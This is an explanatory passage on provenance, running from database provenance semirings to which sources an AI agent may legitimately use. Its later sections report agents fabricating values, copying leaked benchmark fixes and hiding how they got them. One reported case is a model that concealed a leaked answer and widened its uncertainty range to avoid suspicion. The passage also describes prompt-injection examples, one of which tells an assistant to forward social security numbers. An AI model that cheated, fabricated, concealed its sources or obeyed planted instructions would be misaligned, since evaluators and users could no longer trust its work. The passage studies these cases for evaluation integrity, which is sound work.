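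Trust can also come in degrees. In an example from Tannen's *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (2017), one zoologist's notes list what cats eat, another's list the colours of those animals, and a third person combines the two. "Grey" has two derivations, one through mice with confidence 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and one through rats with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Addition here means taking the larger value, so "grey" has confidence 0.72. "Red" can be derived only through mice, with confidence 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Tannen notes that tracking only which inputs were used together amounts to keeping a log, and that judging trust also requires tracking the alternative derivations.

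The minimal witnesses, {r} for (d, e) and {s} for (f, e), are enough to apply the yes-or-no trust rule without the full polynomial. Equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses, so they get the same verdict. That is reassuring for questions of evidence, but it means the rule cannot enforce a restriction on copying. Suppose the travel portal may use ExternalTours to find agencies but may not republish text from it. The query that takes "HarborCruz" from Agencies complies and the one that takes it from ExternalTours does not, but both have the polynomial t₂t₇. Cheney and colleagues proved that no choice of semiring can express where-provenance in general.

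Authors use the terms "why-provenance" and "lineage" differently. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the plain set of contributing rows, which Cheney and colleagues call "lineage". Tannen lists three meanings of "lineage" in the database literature, and many people use the word for provenance of any kind.

### Recording provenance or reconstructing it

In what Cheney and colleagues call the eager approach, the database records provenance while the query runs. Developers modify the query so that it carries tags into the output along with the data. This slows the query and takes up storage. Tannen puts the overhead at about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system for research groups. But the provenance remains available if the source data later disappears.

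The lazy approach records nothing in advance. When a user asks where a result came from, software works it out from the result, the source data and the query. To trace BayTours, the data-warehouse system WHIPS runs a reverse query that repeats the join and the selection of boat tours, and adds the conditions that the name is BayTours and the phone number is 415-1200. The query returns two pairs, which WHIPS splits into t₁, t₅ and t₆. The lazy approach requires no changes to an existing database and no extra work until someone asks, but it fails if the source data is gone.

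Reconstruction can also find a derivation that never took place. SPIDER is a lazy tool for debugging the rules that move data from one database to another. Suppose one rule copies every row of table R into table T. For every row of S, a second rule requires T to contain a row with the same first value and any second value. If R contains (1, 2) and S contains (1, 3), T ends up with the single row (1, 2).

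SPIDER finds two routes to that row, one from R and one from S, because the row satisfies both rules. But the rule for S could not have produced the 2. Cheney and colleagues call this route arguably "spurious". ORCHESTRA, which records provenance during the transfer, would list only the derivation from R. Searching for a value's source after the fact always carries this risk, because a match shows only that a source could have supplied the value.

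### Sums and averages

Looking for matches can also miss a legitimate source. Another query in the travel example computes the average price of boat tours to each destination and returns the averages above $250. Santa Cruz has one boat tour at exactly $250, so it is excluded. Monterey has two, at $400 and $200. The only result is $300, which appears in neither table, although it is computed entirely from the two Monterey rows, t₆ and t₇.

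The output doesn't connect the $300 to a destination, so to trace it, WHIPS needs an intermediate table with the average for each destination. It finds $300 next to Monterey in that table, and a second reverse query then retrieves the boat tours to Monterey.

Withdrawing trust is also more complicated for computed values. Removing t₇ raises the Monterey average to $400. Removing t₆ lowers it to $200, and the row disappears because the average no longer exceeds $250. Removing an untrusted input can therefore change a value without removing its row, which is hard to record in a tag on the row.

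Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, give the example of a department with three salaries, 20, 10 and 15. The total is 45, but six other totals are possible if one or two of the salary rows are invalid. In the worst case, the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the number of rows, so a table that lists them all soon becomes unmanageable.

Their solution puts the provenance inside the value:

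p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15.

The symbol ⊗ attaches a tag to a number, and the same short expression gives the total for any values of the tags. If the user sets p₃ to 0 and the other tags to 1, the total is 30. If the tags count copies of each row, with two of the first, three of the second and one of the third, the total is 85.

This method works for operations in which order and grouping do not matter, such as sums and minimums. It does not work for averages, because the average of several averages can differ from the overall average. A condition such as "the department's total exceeds 40" depends on which rows the user trusts, so it has no truth value until the tags have values. Amsterdamer and colleagues leave the comparison in the provenance as an unevaluated symbol.

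*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) replaces that symbol with an ordinary tag. Its method works for any aggregate function, including averages, and adds a form of subtraction, called monus, to the semiring. For whole numbers, monus is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 monus 5 is 0. In general, the method has to go through every combination of present and absent rows, but faster algorithms exist for many conditions on counts, sums, minimums and maximums. The method runs in ProvSQL, a working provenance system.

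Sen and colleagues also wrote machine-checked proofs, which exposed several false statements about basic semirings in earlier papers. Experts have made mistakes about how provenance behaves even when queries are fully specified.

### Missing answers

Users may also ask why something is absent from a result. For example, HarborCruz does not appear in a list of agencies with bus tours because ExternalTours contains no bus tour under its name. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) proves that, for queries without negation, the ultimate reason is always that some input row is missing. *PUG* (2018), which treats present and missing answers in one framework, explains an absence by going through every potential derivation and showing why it failed. Someone must first decide which potential rows to consider, since one can always imagine more.

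The trust rule becomes unreliable when a query uses negation. For example, a query for agencies without boat tours currently returns nothing, but it would return HarborCruz if t₇ were removed. Withdrawing trust from an input can therefore add a result as well as remove one, so setting the untrusted tag to false in the existing polynomial is no longer enough.

Earlier definitions of lineage differed on what a result depends on when a query keeps a row because that row does not occur in a second table. The original definition includes the whole second table, while Trio, a database system for uncertain data, includes none of it. The broader definition seems better for judging a claim of absence, because any row in the second table could have refuted the claim.

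Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, track the absence of facts directly. They give a fact two tags, such as p for its presence and p̄ for its absence, and set p · p̄ = 0 because a fact cannot be both present and absent. One of their examples is a network of three points with arrows from b to a, b to c and a to c. A point is dominant if it has an arrow to every other point and no arrow comes back, so b is dominant and a is not.

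To explain why a is missing from the answer, Grädel and Tannen compute the provenance of the statement that a is not dominant. It is

p̄ + t,

where p̄ stands for the missing arrow from a to b, and t for the existing arrow from b to a. Each term is a complete explanation by itself. The same expression shows how to repair the network so that a becomes dominant. Both terms must become 0, so one has to add the arrow from a to b and remove the arrow from b to a.

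### From queries to language models

All these definitions are relative to a particular query. The eager approach modifies the query, and the lazy approach works backwards through it. Both work because a query consists of a few known operations, and each operation has a rule for passing tags from its input to its output.

A language model follows no such rules when it turns its context (the text it receives) into output. A developer can inspect every multiplication in the model, but none corresponds to copying a cell or joining two rows. Any part of the context can also affect any word of the output. If "contributed to" means "had some effect on", the lineage of every amount an agent writes could include everything it has read, which is too broad to be useful.

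One could try to find witnesses by removing a file from the context and rerunning the model to see whether the amount still appears. That can produce useful evidence, but the guarantees from database theory do not apply. The same context can lead to different outputs on different runs. Models are also not monotone, since extra text can change an answer, so a short list of witnesses need not represent the rest. A model may also produce the right amount without any file, from its training data or by guessing.

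A database query can produce a value that has no source in the data, for example by adding a row with the constant amount $29.60. Cheney and colleagues give such a row an empty lineage, which they distinguish from the undefined lineage of a row that is not in the result. In these terms, an invented amount has an empty lineage, but the agent presents it as if it had a source. Anyone can find the constant by reading the query, but a model contains no comparable text.

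The theory still applies to any step that an agent delegates to ordinary software, such as a query or a spreadsheet formula, and the provenance of that step can be as exact as in the travel example. This provenance ends at any value the model supplied itself. When an early version of DREAMS invented an input for a later simulation, exact provenance would have traced the final result back to that input and no further. A run record can show what the agent had read before it supplied the value. But if two of the files it read contained the same number, as two cells contain "HarborCruz", the record would not show which one the agent used, and there would be no query from which to work it out.

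## What counts as a legitimate input

Provenance identifies where a value came from, but deciding whether the agent should have used that source requires a separate rule. For example, the trust rule for database polynomials can be applied only after someone has marked each input row as trusted or untrusted.

Whether a source is acceptable depends on the task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source library, and the library's maintainers have already published a fix. If she needs working software, the agent should find the published fix and apply it, as a good engineer would. If she is testing whether the agent can fix bugs itself, applying the published fix invalidates the test.

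### Four conditions

A source is legitimate for a task if it meets four conditions:

1. Specification: it is the source that the task names, or a substitute that the person who set the task permits.
2. Authorisation: the agent has permission to use it for this purpose, from someone entitled to give that permission.
3. Date: it is current for the task, meaning that it reflects the point in time the task is about.
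4. Independence: it does not give away an answer that the agent should work out for itself.

The inputs specified for a task can differ from those the agent is authorised to use, because different people decide each. A manager may tell an agent to take figures from a payroll database that she has no right to open. The database is then the specified source, but its owner has not authorised the agent to use it.

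Agents also aren't necessarily authorised to use everything they can access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking exercise in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. The agents could open the file, but nobody had intended them to take the answer from it.

The date condition usually favours the newest version of a source, such as this year's expense policy over last year's. But in a test built from an old bug, the agent should use the old version of the code and see nothing newer. Comparing two documents can show that they conflict, but not which one is out of date. Wang and colleagues therefore treat invalidating a source as a judgment that also requires information about authority and time.

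Independence matters only when the task is a test or a cross-check. In run B, the employee never explained why she had forbidden the file. Perhaps the accounts department had typed the receipt amounts into it to compare with the agent's. Copying them would make the comparison worthless, because any typing error would appear in both versions. If the file was instead a colleague's private record, the agent violated the colleague's privacy but did not spoil a check. The agent should have obeyed the ban in either case.

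An input can fail the independence condition, and so be illegitimate, without any misconduct by the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed 731 programming tasks from a widely used test of coding agents. In 22 of them, the main defect was that the instructions gave away details of the solution or the hidden tests. An agent has to read its instructions, so it could hardly have avoided seeing these details.

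### Six hard cases

**A true value recalled from training data.** Suppose an agent must take a company's founding year from a supplied report but instead writes the correct year from memory. This fails the specification condition. Recalling a value that changes, such as the number of employees, may also fail the date condition, because training data has a cutoff. If the user had asked for the year without naming a source, recall would usually be acceptable.

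People disagree more about recall in tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts a fix reproduced from training data as honest work, because the model already had the knowledge when the run began. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, treats training-data contamination as a problem for test developers to avoid. These positions are compatible. An agent that recalls an answer may have behaved honestly, but the answer still fails the independence condition, and the score overstates the agent's ability to solve new problems.

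**A sum done without the calculator.** If the model adds up five receipts itself instead of calling a calculator, all four conditions hold, because it used the right inputs. Any fault is in the calculation step, as with the number DREAMS worked out itself. The sum fails a derivation check if the task required the calculator. If it didn't, opinions will vary with how hard the calculation is. Anyone can add five receipts again, but an engineer who has to reproduce a long calculation will want a tool call that records the exact operation.

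Using a public document in place of an identical private copy, as in the 10-K case, fails the specification condition unless the user permits it. An analyst who only wants the figures may accept either copy, but an auditor may insist on the client's copy, partly to find out whether it differs from the public one.

The agent also needs grounds for believing that the copies are identical. If it could not extract text from the private copy, it could still compare the files' checksums, short codes calculated from each file's bytes. Matching checksums are practically conclusive if the algorithm is modern. Different checksums show little, because saving a document again can change its bytes without changing its figures.

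**Labelled estimates.** If the agent in run C had marked its invented $61.00 and $29.60 as estimates, that would not be fabrication, because it would not be presenting them as amounts from the receipts. The figures would still fail the specification condition in an expense claim, which requires the amounts actually paid. In a budget forecast, they could be legitimate if they had some basis, such as the price of similar meals. People may also disagree about whether labelling the two cells is enough, since the label doesn't carry over to the total. A reader who saw only $160.75 would not know that more than half of it was estimated.

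**A default the user would have accepted.** An agent might set a spreadsheet's currency to US dollars, or enter the last day of the trip as the date of an undated receipt. Some people would accept these choices if the user would have agreed to them. Others would require actual permission, because the agent may be wrong about what she wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a position in between. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should offer a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.

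The agent can fill in a default display currency and tell the user, because the currency is her preference and her acceptance makes it right. The date of a taxi ride is a fact, so the agent needs evidence for it even if the user would accept a default date.

A web page can meet every condition as a source of information and still have no authority to direct the agent. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article on productivity. The article's last line is an instruction for the reader's assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary and point out the odd request without acting on it. The article is a legitimate input to the summary, but the planted line fails the authorisation condition as a command.

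The boundary is less clear when the user delegates authority to a page. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the instructions. The model should question the steps that switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. People can reasonably disagree about how strange a step must be before the agent stops to ask, since an agent that questions every step isn't very useful.

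### Correct results from forbidden sources

The best-documented cases come from tests of coding agents. These tests often use a bug that a software project has already fixed. The agent receives the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. The project's own repair, called the reference fix, is often public. It may also be in the agent's copy of the project, because version-control software stores past changes and a carelessly prepared copy can include changes made after the version being tested. An agent that copies the reference fix submits correct code, but as a source, the reference fix fails both the date and the independence conditions.

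Jain, of the coding-software company Cursor, used an auditing agent to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the test that Dan and colleagues later revised. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. The fix came from the public web far more often than from the project's history. Jain then removed the history, blocked all network access except to package registries, and ran the tests again. The table shows the scores on SWE-Bench Pro and on a second test, SWE-bench Multilingual.

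| Model and test | Score with open access | Score with history and web sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5, Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5, Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

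On SWE-Bench Pro, retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points (63%), yet its score fell by only 14.1 points with the seal in place. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the leaked answers. The comparison is rough, because results vary between runs and the seal also blocks legitimate uses of the web. Dan and colleagues similarly report that a leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks. Copying an answer therefore does not prove that the model needed it, but the original score could not be used to tell which tasks the model could solve without copying.

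Dan and colleagues responded by removing the fixes from the projects' history and cutting off network access while the agent worked. They also began applying each repair to a fresh copy of the project before grading it, so an agent could not get credit for changes it had made elsewhere on the machine.

Sealing the environment protects the score but does not stop agents from looking for the answer. Gui gave models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with no network access and no later version history, and nearly every model still searched. The models typically tried to solve the task themselves first and started searching when they got stuck. Some went on to search the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes, or the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code.

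Gui counts seeing a later change as cheating only if the agent was looking for the fix. Listing a project's full history is routine engineering, so an agent that comes across a later change that way has done honest work. This standard is sensible for judging the agent's conduct but less useful for deciding whether to trust the score, because an agent can copy a fix it came across by accident.

Anthropic documented an accident of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the uncertainty range around the number to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not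 implausibly tight".

The search seems to have been a genuine mistake. Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity found nothing concerning when the model wrote the query, but found patterns associated with cheating once the answer appeared. The model could not unsee the number, but it could have reported the leak. Instead it submitted a correct value with a made-up account of how uncertain it was. The transcript came from an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic has not observed this behaviour in the final version.

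### When nobody has stated a rule

The instructions in the Mythos case were explicit, but often nobody has listed the permitted sources. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that CAISI searched its old test records for cheating. In at least 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the agent succeeded by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. CAISI had never told the models not to do this.

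The agents had broken no written rule, but CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* still classes such runs as cheating. It argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not on the explicit rules or what the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead requires an action that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly against its rules. An evaluator who forgot to forbid walkthroughs can throw out the score under CAISI's definition, but under AISI's would first have to show that walkthroughs were out of scope. CAISI's definition is better for deciding whether to rely on a result, but it would be unfair to blame an agent for violating an intention that nobody expressed and that it could not have inferred.

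CAISI infers unstated rules by considering what would be available in the real situation that a test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up how somebody fixed it later, so an agent may not use the later fix. The same reasoning can also permit a source. In a test where agents had to exploit a known software flaw, CAISI's instructions limited them to the information and files provided. But human security researchers would often download the program's source code and inspect it, so CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to do the same.

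According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents taking that test may now download and inspect the source code but may not look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. CAISI also took its coding tests offline completely, while its hacking tests still allow agents to install software and visit approved sites. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the software that reviews run records, which suggests that a derivation check works better when the legitimate sources are written down.

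In everyday work, the person who assigns the task takes the evaluator's place, and the agent has to infer what that person wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to find the best action in situations that rules do not cover. OpenAI requires a scope of autonomy that the user and the model both understand, covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, which data it may access and when it must stop for approval. Under such an arrangement, an agent can reasonably choose between two public exchange-rate tables. But it should not open a colleague's mailbox to get a missing receipt that is probably there, because the user's wish for a finished spreadsheet does not give the agent the colleague's permission.

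### Disclosure as a remedy

An agent can often make an unlisted source acceptable by disclosing it. Suppose the employee had never mentioned the file in run B. The agent could have entered the two amounts, marked both cells, and added a note saying that the last two scans failed and that it took those amounts from a named file in the same folder. She could then accept the substitute, check it, or delete the two entries. Her acceptance would satisfy the specification condition after the fact. The agent would have to mark the cells too, because the spreadsheet may reach someone who never sees the note.

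Disclosure helps less with the other conditions. It can help when a source is old, because a reader who knows that an exchange rate is from March can decide whether it is recent enough. But disclosing unauthorised use does not authorise it. In the actual run B, the employee had forbidden the file, so the agent should have asked before opening it. She might forgive the breach and keep the amounts, but if the file belonged to a colleague, she had no authority to permit its use. It is also better to ask first when using a source costs money or reveals private information, since a later note cannot reverse either.

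Disclosing a leak does not make the answer independent of it either. If the Mythos model had reported the leak, its number would still have been the leaked answer, so the evaluators could not have used it to judge what the model could work out. But the report would have let them discard the run instead of counting it as a success.

The remedy also depends on agents disclosing what they did, and they often don't. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

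A user who asks only about forbidden sources will miss any that the agent has classed as permitted. It is better to ask for every source behind each value and then decide which are acceptable. The list is only the agent's own account, so the user still has to check it against the run record.

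## Whether a correct output can still deserve rejection

Suppose the employee learns from run B's record that two amounts came from the file she had told the agent to leave alone. She has compared every entry with the paper receipts, so she knows the spreadsheet is correct. Or suppose the agent in run C had invented two amounts, $63.10 and $27.50, that happened to match the receipts. The five main arguments for rejecting such a spreadsheet concern information, reliability, accountability, incentives and authorisation. They hold under different conditions, and some are reasons to distrust the agent rather than to reject its work.

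### What a matching entry tells the employee

The argument from information applies to the lucky version of run C:

1. The employee wants the entry so that she can learn what amount is on the receipt.
2. An entry is evidence of that amount only if the agent would probably have entered something else had the receipt been different.
3. An agent that invents an amount without reading the receipt would have entered the same amount whatever was on it.
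4. An invented entry is therefore no evidence of the amount on the receipt, even if the two match.

Suppose 1,000 amounts are equally plausible for the fourth receipt. A file reader returns the right one 95% of the time and otherwise returns one of the other 999 at random. If the reader returns $63.10, the probability that this is the amount on the receipt rises from 0.1% to 95%, but it stays at 0.1% if the agent invents the figure.

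Philosophers have discussed lucky true beliefs since 1963, when Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reliabilism, the problem is that such a person has solid grounds but could easily have been wrong. Suppose an employee's agent has read receipts correctly for months, then invents a figure of $63.10 that happens to match the receipt. If she believed that figure, she would be in Smith's position.

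An invented amount is usually based on some information. The agent may have seen the card total, and it knows roughly what a restaurant meal costs. In run C, the two invented amounts add up to $90.60, as the real ones do, so their sum is informative. But the employee already has the card statement, and a guess based on typical prices is only an estimate. If the agent presents that estimate as something it read, she will give it far more weight than it deserves.

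The argument stops applying once she has compared the entry with the paper receipt, because the receipt gives her all the evidence she needs. It also doesn't apply to run B. If the accounts department typed the forbidden file from the same receipts, the file is good evidence of what is on them.

### A right answer and the next one

The argument from reliability looks ahead to the agent's later work:

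1. The employee will give the agent similar tasks, and it will probably use the same method.
2. That method is unreliable.
3. One right answer from an unreliable method does not make the next answer likely to be right.
4. She should therefore not rely on the agent's next answer just because this one was right.

This conclusion doesn't justify rejecting the present spreadsheet. To reject that too, she would have to hold that an unreliable source makes a correct output worse. A long debate about knowledge concerns almost the same claim.

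In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The simplest version defines knowledge as a true belief from a reliable process. This explains why a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but it makes it hard to explain why knowledge is better than a lucky guess. *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (Zagzebski, 2003) compares a belief with a cup of espresso. People value a reliable espresso machine because they value good espresso, but a good cup tastes the same whether or not the machine that made it is reliable.

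The swamping problem is that the value of a true belief "swamps" whatever a reliable source might have added. *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, and the second is that reliable production does not raise the value of a belief that is already true. It seems to follow that knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable source. Veritism, the view that only acquiring true beliefs matters in inquiry, supports the second premise.

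Zagzebski's own solution is to treat a belief as more like an act than a product. Love of truth can then make a belief better, just as a good motive can make an act better, because the believer gets credit for reaching the truth. Even if she is right about beliefs, this doesn't help with spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet is as separate from the agent as coffee is from the machine that made it. On her account, nothing about the agent makes the spreadsheet better or worse.

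Goldman and Olsson accept both premises for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusion follows. The belief itself may be no better for having a reliable source, but the person who holds it is better off, because she is more likely to form other true beliefs later. If *K* stands for knowing something, *T* for merely believing it truly, and *F* for having further true beliefs of a similar kind, their claim is

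P(*F* | *K*) > P(*F* | *T*).

Olsson gives the example of a traveller to Larissa who must choose the correct road at three junctions. At the first, a resident correctly tells him to go right and offers to accompany him. The resident may know the way or may have guessed. The traveller takes the correct road in either case, but he is better off with a guide who knows the way. If that guide is right 95% of the time at each junction and a guesser is right half the time, the traveller's chance of choosing correctly at both remaining junctions is about 90% with the guide who knows and 25% with the guesser.

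The claim depends on four conditions that Olsson says normally hold:

- *Non-uniqueness*: the same kind of problem tends to come up again.
- *Cross-temporal access*: a method that someone has used once tends to be available later.
- *Learning*: people tend to reuse a method that has given them no trouble.
- *Generality*: a method that has been reliable tends to remain so.

Kvanvig (2010) objects in *The Swamping Problem Redux* that these are contingent regularities about the future, whereas the value of knowledge should follow from its nature. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but the employee isn't defending one, and she can find out whether the conditions hold for her agent. She travels often, so the problem will recur. The access condition is less certain to hold in run B, because there may be no forbidden file to copy from after the next trip. The generality condition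 is also doubtful, since a developer can replace the model behind the agent at any time.

Another objection is that a reliable method might raise the chance of future true beliefs just as much even if no one used it this time. Olsson replies that the learning condition requires the method to have actually been used. The agent that invented entries for the images of bills could have read the images by a method it didn't try. So checking that an agent had access to a working tool can't replace checking that it used the tool.

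Reliability is not the only thing that matters, however. Olsson discusses a false belief produced by a reliable method, like the file reader's about the smudged receipt. Such a belief may be nearly as good a sign that later beliefs will be true as a true belief from the same method. Olsson answers that a belief's value also depends on whether it is true, so the false one is still worse.

Olsson calls the extra value in this reply "indicator value". Medical test results can have it because they indicate good health, even though they don't cause it. A bad indicator is a reason to worry about what the agent produces next, but it doesn't make a correct spreadsheet any worse. Olsson also believes that a reliable source makes a true belief more likely to last, which helps a person who acts on it over time. That doesn't count against the spreadsheet either, because a saved entry stays the same however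 the agent obtained it.

All of this assumes that someone already knows the output is right, as does an example Olsson takes from Kvanvig. A shopper with an accurate list of shops that sell chocolate gains nothing by learning that those shops are also likely to sell it. But a shopper who doesn't know whether the list is accurate has good reason to ask how it was compiled. Most users of agents are in that position. For them, the method is part of the evidence that the output is right, and an unreliable method is a reason not to use the output until they have checked it.

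### Records that other people have to audit

An expense claim also has readers who were not on the trip, and the argument from accountability starts with them:

1. The claim is a record that an auditor may have to check.
2. The auditor checks an entry by tracing it to its source.
3. An invented entry has no source, and an entry with a false source sends the auditor to the wrong place.
4. The record therefore fails to do its job, even if every entry is true.

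An auditor can check the entries against the paper receipts without knowing who typed them or how, as long as the receipts exist and the auditor has time to go through them. If the employee throws the receipts away, the auditor has only the spreadsheet and the information about how it was made. Two areas of human work have strict rules about derivation, largely because people in them can rarely repeat the original observation.

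In publicly funded health research in the United States, a correct result can still involve misconduct. HHS revised its misconduct rules in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, by Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. The made-up data may be accurate. A researcher who skips a patient's appointment and writes down a blood pressure of 128 has fabricated a measurement, even if a nurse measured 128 that morning. A plagiarized result can also be correct, since the fault lies in where it came from. However, a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and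 honest error does not count.

The other area is drug manufacturing, where the US Food and Drug Administration issued *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (current good manufacturing practice) after its inspectors found more and more problems with manufacturers' data. According to FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format*, data must be "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, an original or true copy, and accurate", usually abbreviated as ALCOA. All of these requirements except accuracy concern the record and its history rather than the value itself.

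Unlike the misconduct rule, this standard does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Suppose a technician notes a weight on scrap paper, types the correct figure into the batch record the next day and throws the paper away. This is not research misconduct, but the entry is neither contemporaneous nor an original, and nobody can check whether it is a true copy.

The two rules would classify the receipts differently if a person had treated laboratory data in the same way:

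| What happened | Research-misconduct rule | Drug-record standard |
|---|---|---|
| Invented amount that happens to be right | Fabrication, if the person acted knowingly or recklessly | Fails, because it is not an original or a true copy |
| Right amount from another file, presented as a reading of the receipt | Not fabrication, but possibly falsification | Fails, because the record misstates the original |
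| Wrong amount read from a smudged receipt | Honest error | Fails, because it is inaccurate |

US law deems a drug adulterated if the methods used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. A practical reason for this strict rule is that many laboratory tests destroy the tablet, so a manufacturer can test only a small sample and has to infer the quality of the rest from how it made them.

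These precedents support derivation checks where output checks are weak. They are less persuasive when someone can compare an agent's spreadsheet, entry by entry, with surviving receipts. Throwing away five correct amounts because a file reader failed to log its calls would be excessive.

### What accepting a result rewards

Accepting a result can reward the method that produced it. A user may give the agent a good rating, which its developer may use to train the next model, or a company may renew its subscription. If rewarding a behaviour makes it more frequent, and invented amounts are usually wrong, then rewarding an invented amount that happens to be correct will lead to more wrong amounts later. According to this argument from incentives, it is better to reject invented amounts even when they are correct.

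This argument is weak for an individual employee. Her decision has a negligible effect on any model's training, and if she rejects a correct spreadsheet, she has to spend time redoing it. The argument is much stronger for a developer whose grading rule applies to millions of training runs, because each exception becomes part of what the model learns. Estimates of the size of this effect depend on the experiments on rewarding steps.

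A more worrying objection is that penalties may teach an agent to hide its fabrications better. If a grader rejects only the fabrications an agent admits to, the agent does best by admitting nothing. That is a good reason to compare outputs with the logged tool calls and to avoid penalising honest disclosure, but not to reward the fabrications.

It is also possible to use a result without rewarding the agent for it. After checking the amounts, the employee can keep the spreadsheet and still give the agent a low rating for inventing two of them. A developer can exclude a run from training without deleting the correct file it produced. The incentive argument is therefore mainly a reason to withhold the reward.

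### Using a source without permission

The argument from authorisation is the only one of the five that would be just as strong if the agent were perfectly accurate:

1. Whoever controls a source may decide who uses it and for what purpose.
2. The agent used the source without that person's permission.
3. Keeping the result continues the unauthorised use.
4. The employee should therefore reject the result unless the person in control of the source consents.

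The third premise is the weakest. In run B, the fourth amount, $63.10, is printed on the employee's own receipt. If the forbidden file belongs to a colleague, he may reasonably object to the agent opening it, but he has no claim over the amount, and deleting the amount would not restore his privacy.

Whether the premise holds depends on whether the employee could get the same information from a permitted source. US criminal courts apply a similar test to evidence from unlawful searches. They generally exclude even reliable evidence, mainly to deter the police from such searches. But they can admit it if the police also obtained it from an independent, lawful source. The employee has such a source, because she can enter the two amounts from her paper receipts. If an agent had instead taken a colleague's salary from a private payroll file, she would have no permitted way to obtain it, and an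 accurate figure would violate the colleague's privacy more than a wrong one.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The opposing view is that an output's origin doesn't matter if a check can establish that the output is right. If someone says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. The answer is equally correct whether the person used an algorithm or guessed.

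Computer-checked proofs extend this to some of the hardest results in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

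In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for solving this problem, and the same for each of six others. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force and reaches unbounded speeds in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

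The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, more than anyone could plausibly read to decide whether they had reasoned well. Nobody needs to read them, either. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the machine check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Such a check almost completely answers the arguments from information and reliability. A false theorem would have almost no chance of passing, so passing is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, whatever produced the proof. Even a very unreliable method can be used, because the checker will reject its failures. A few weeks earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had received a model's proof of a related result from his collaborator Levent Alpöge. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*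 quotes a statement in which Buckmaster calls the proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", but they still verified it in Lean.

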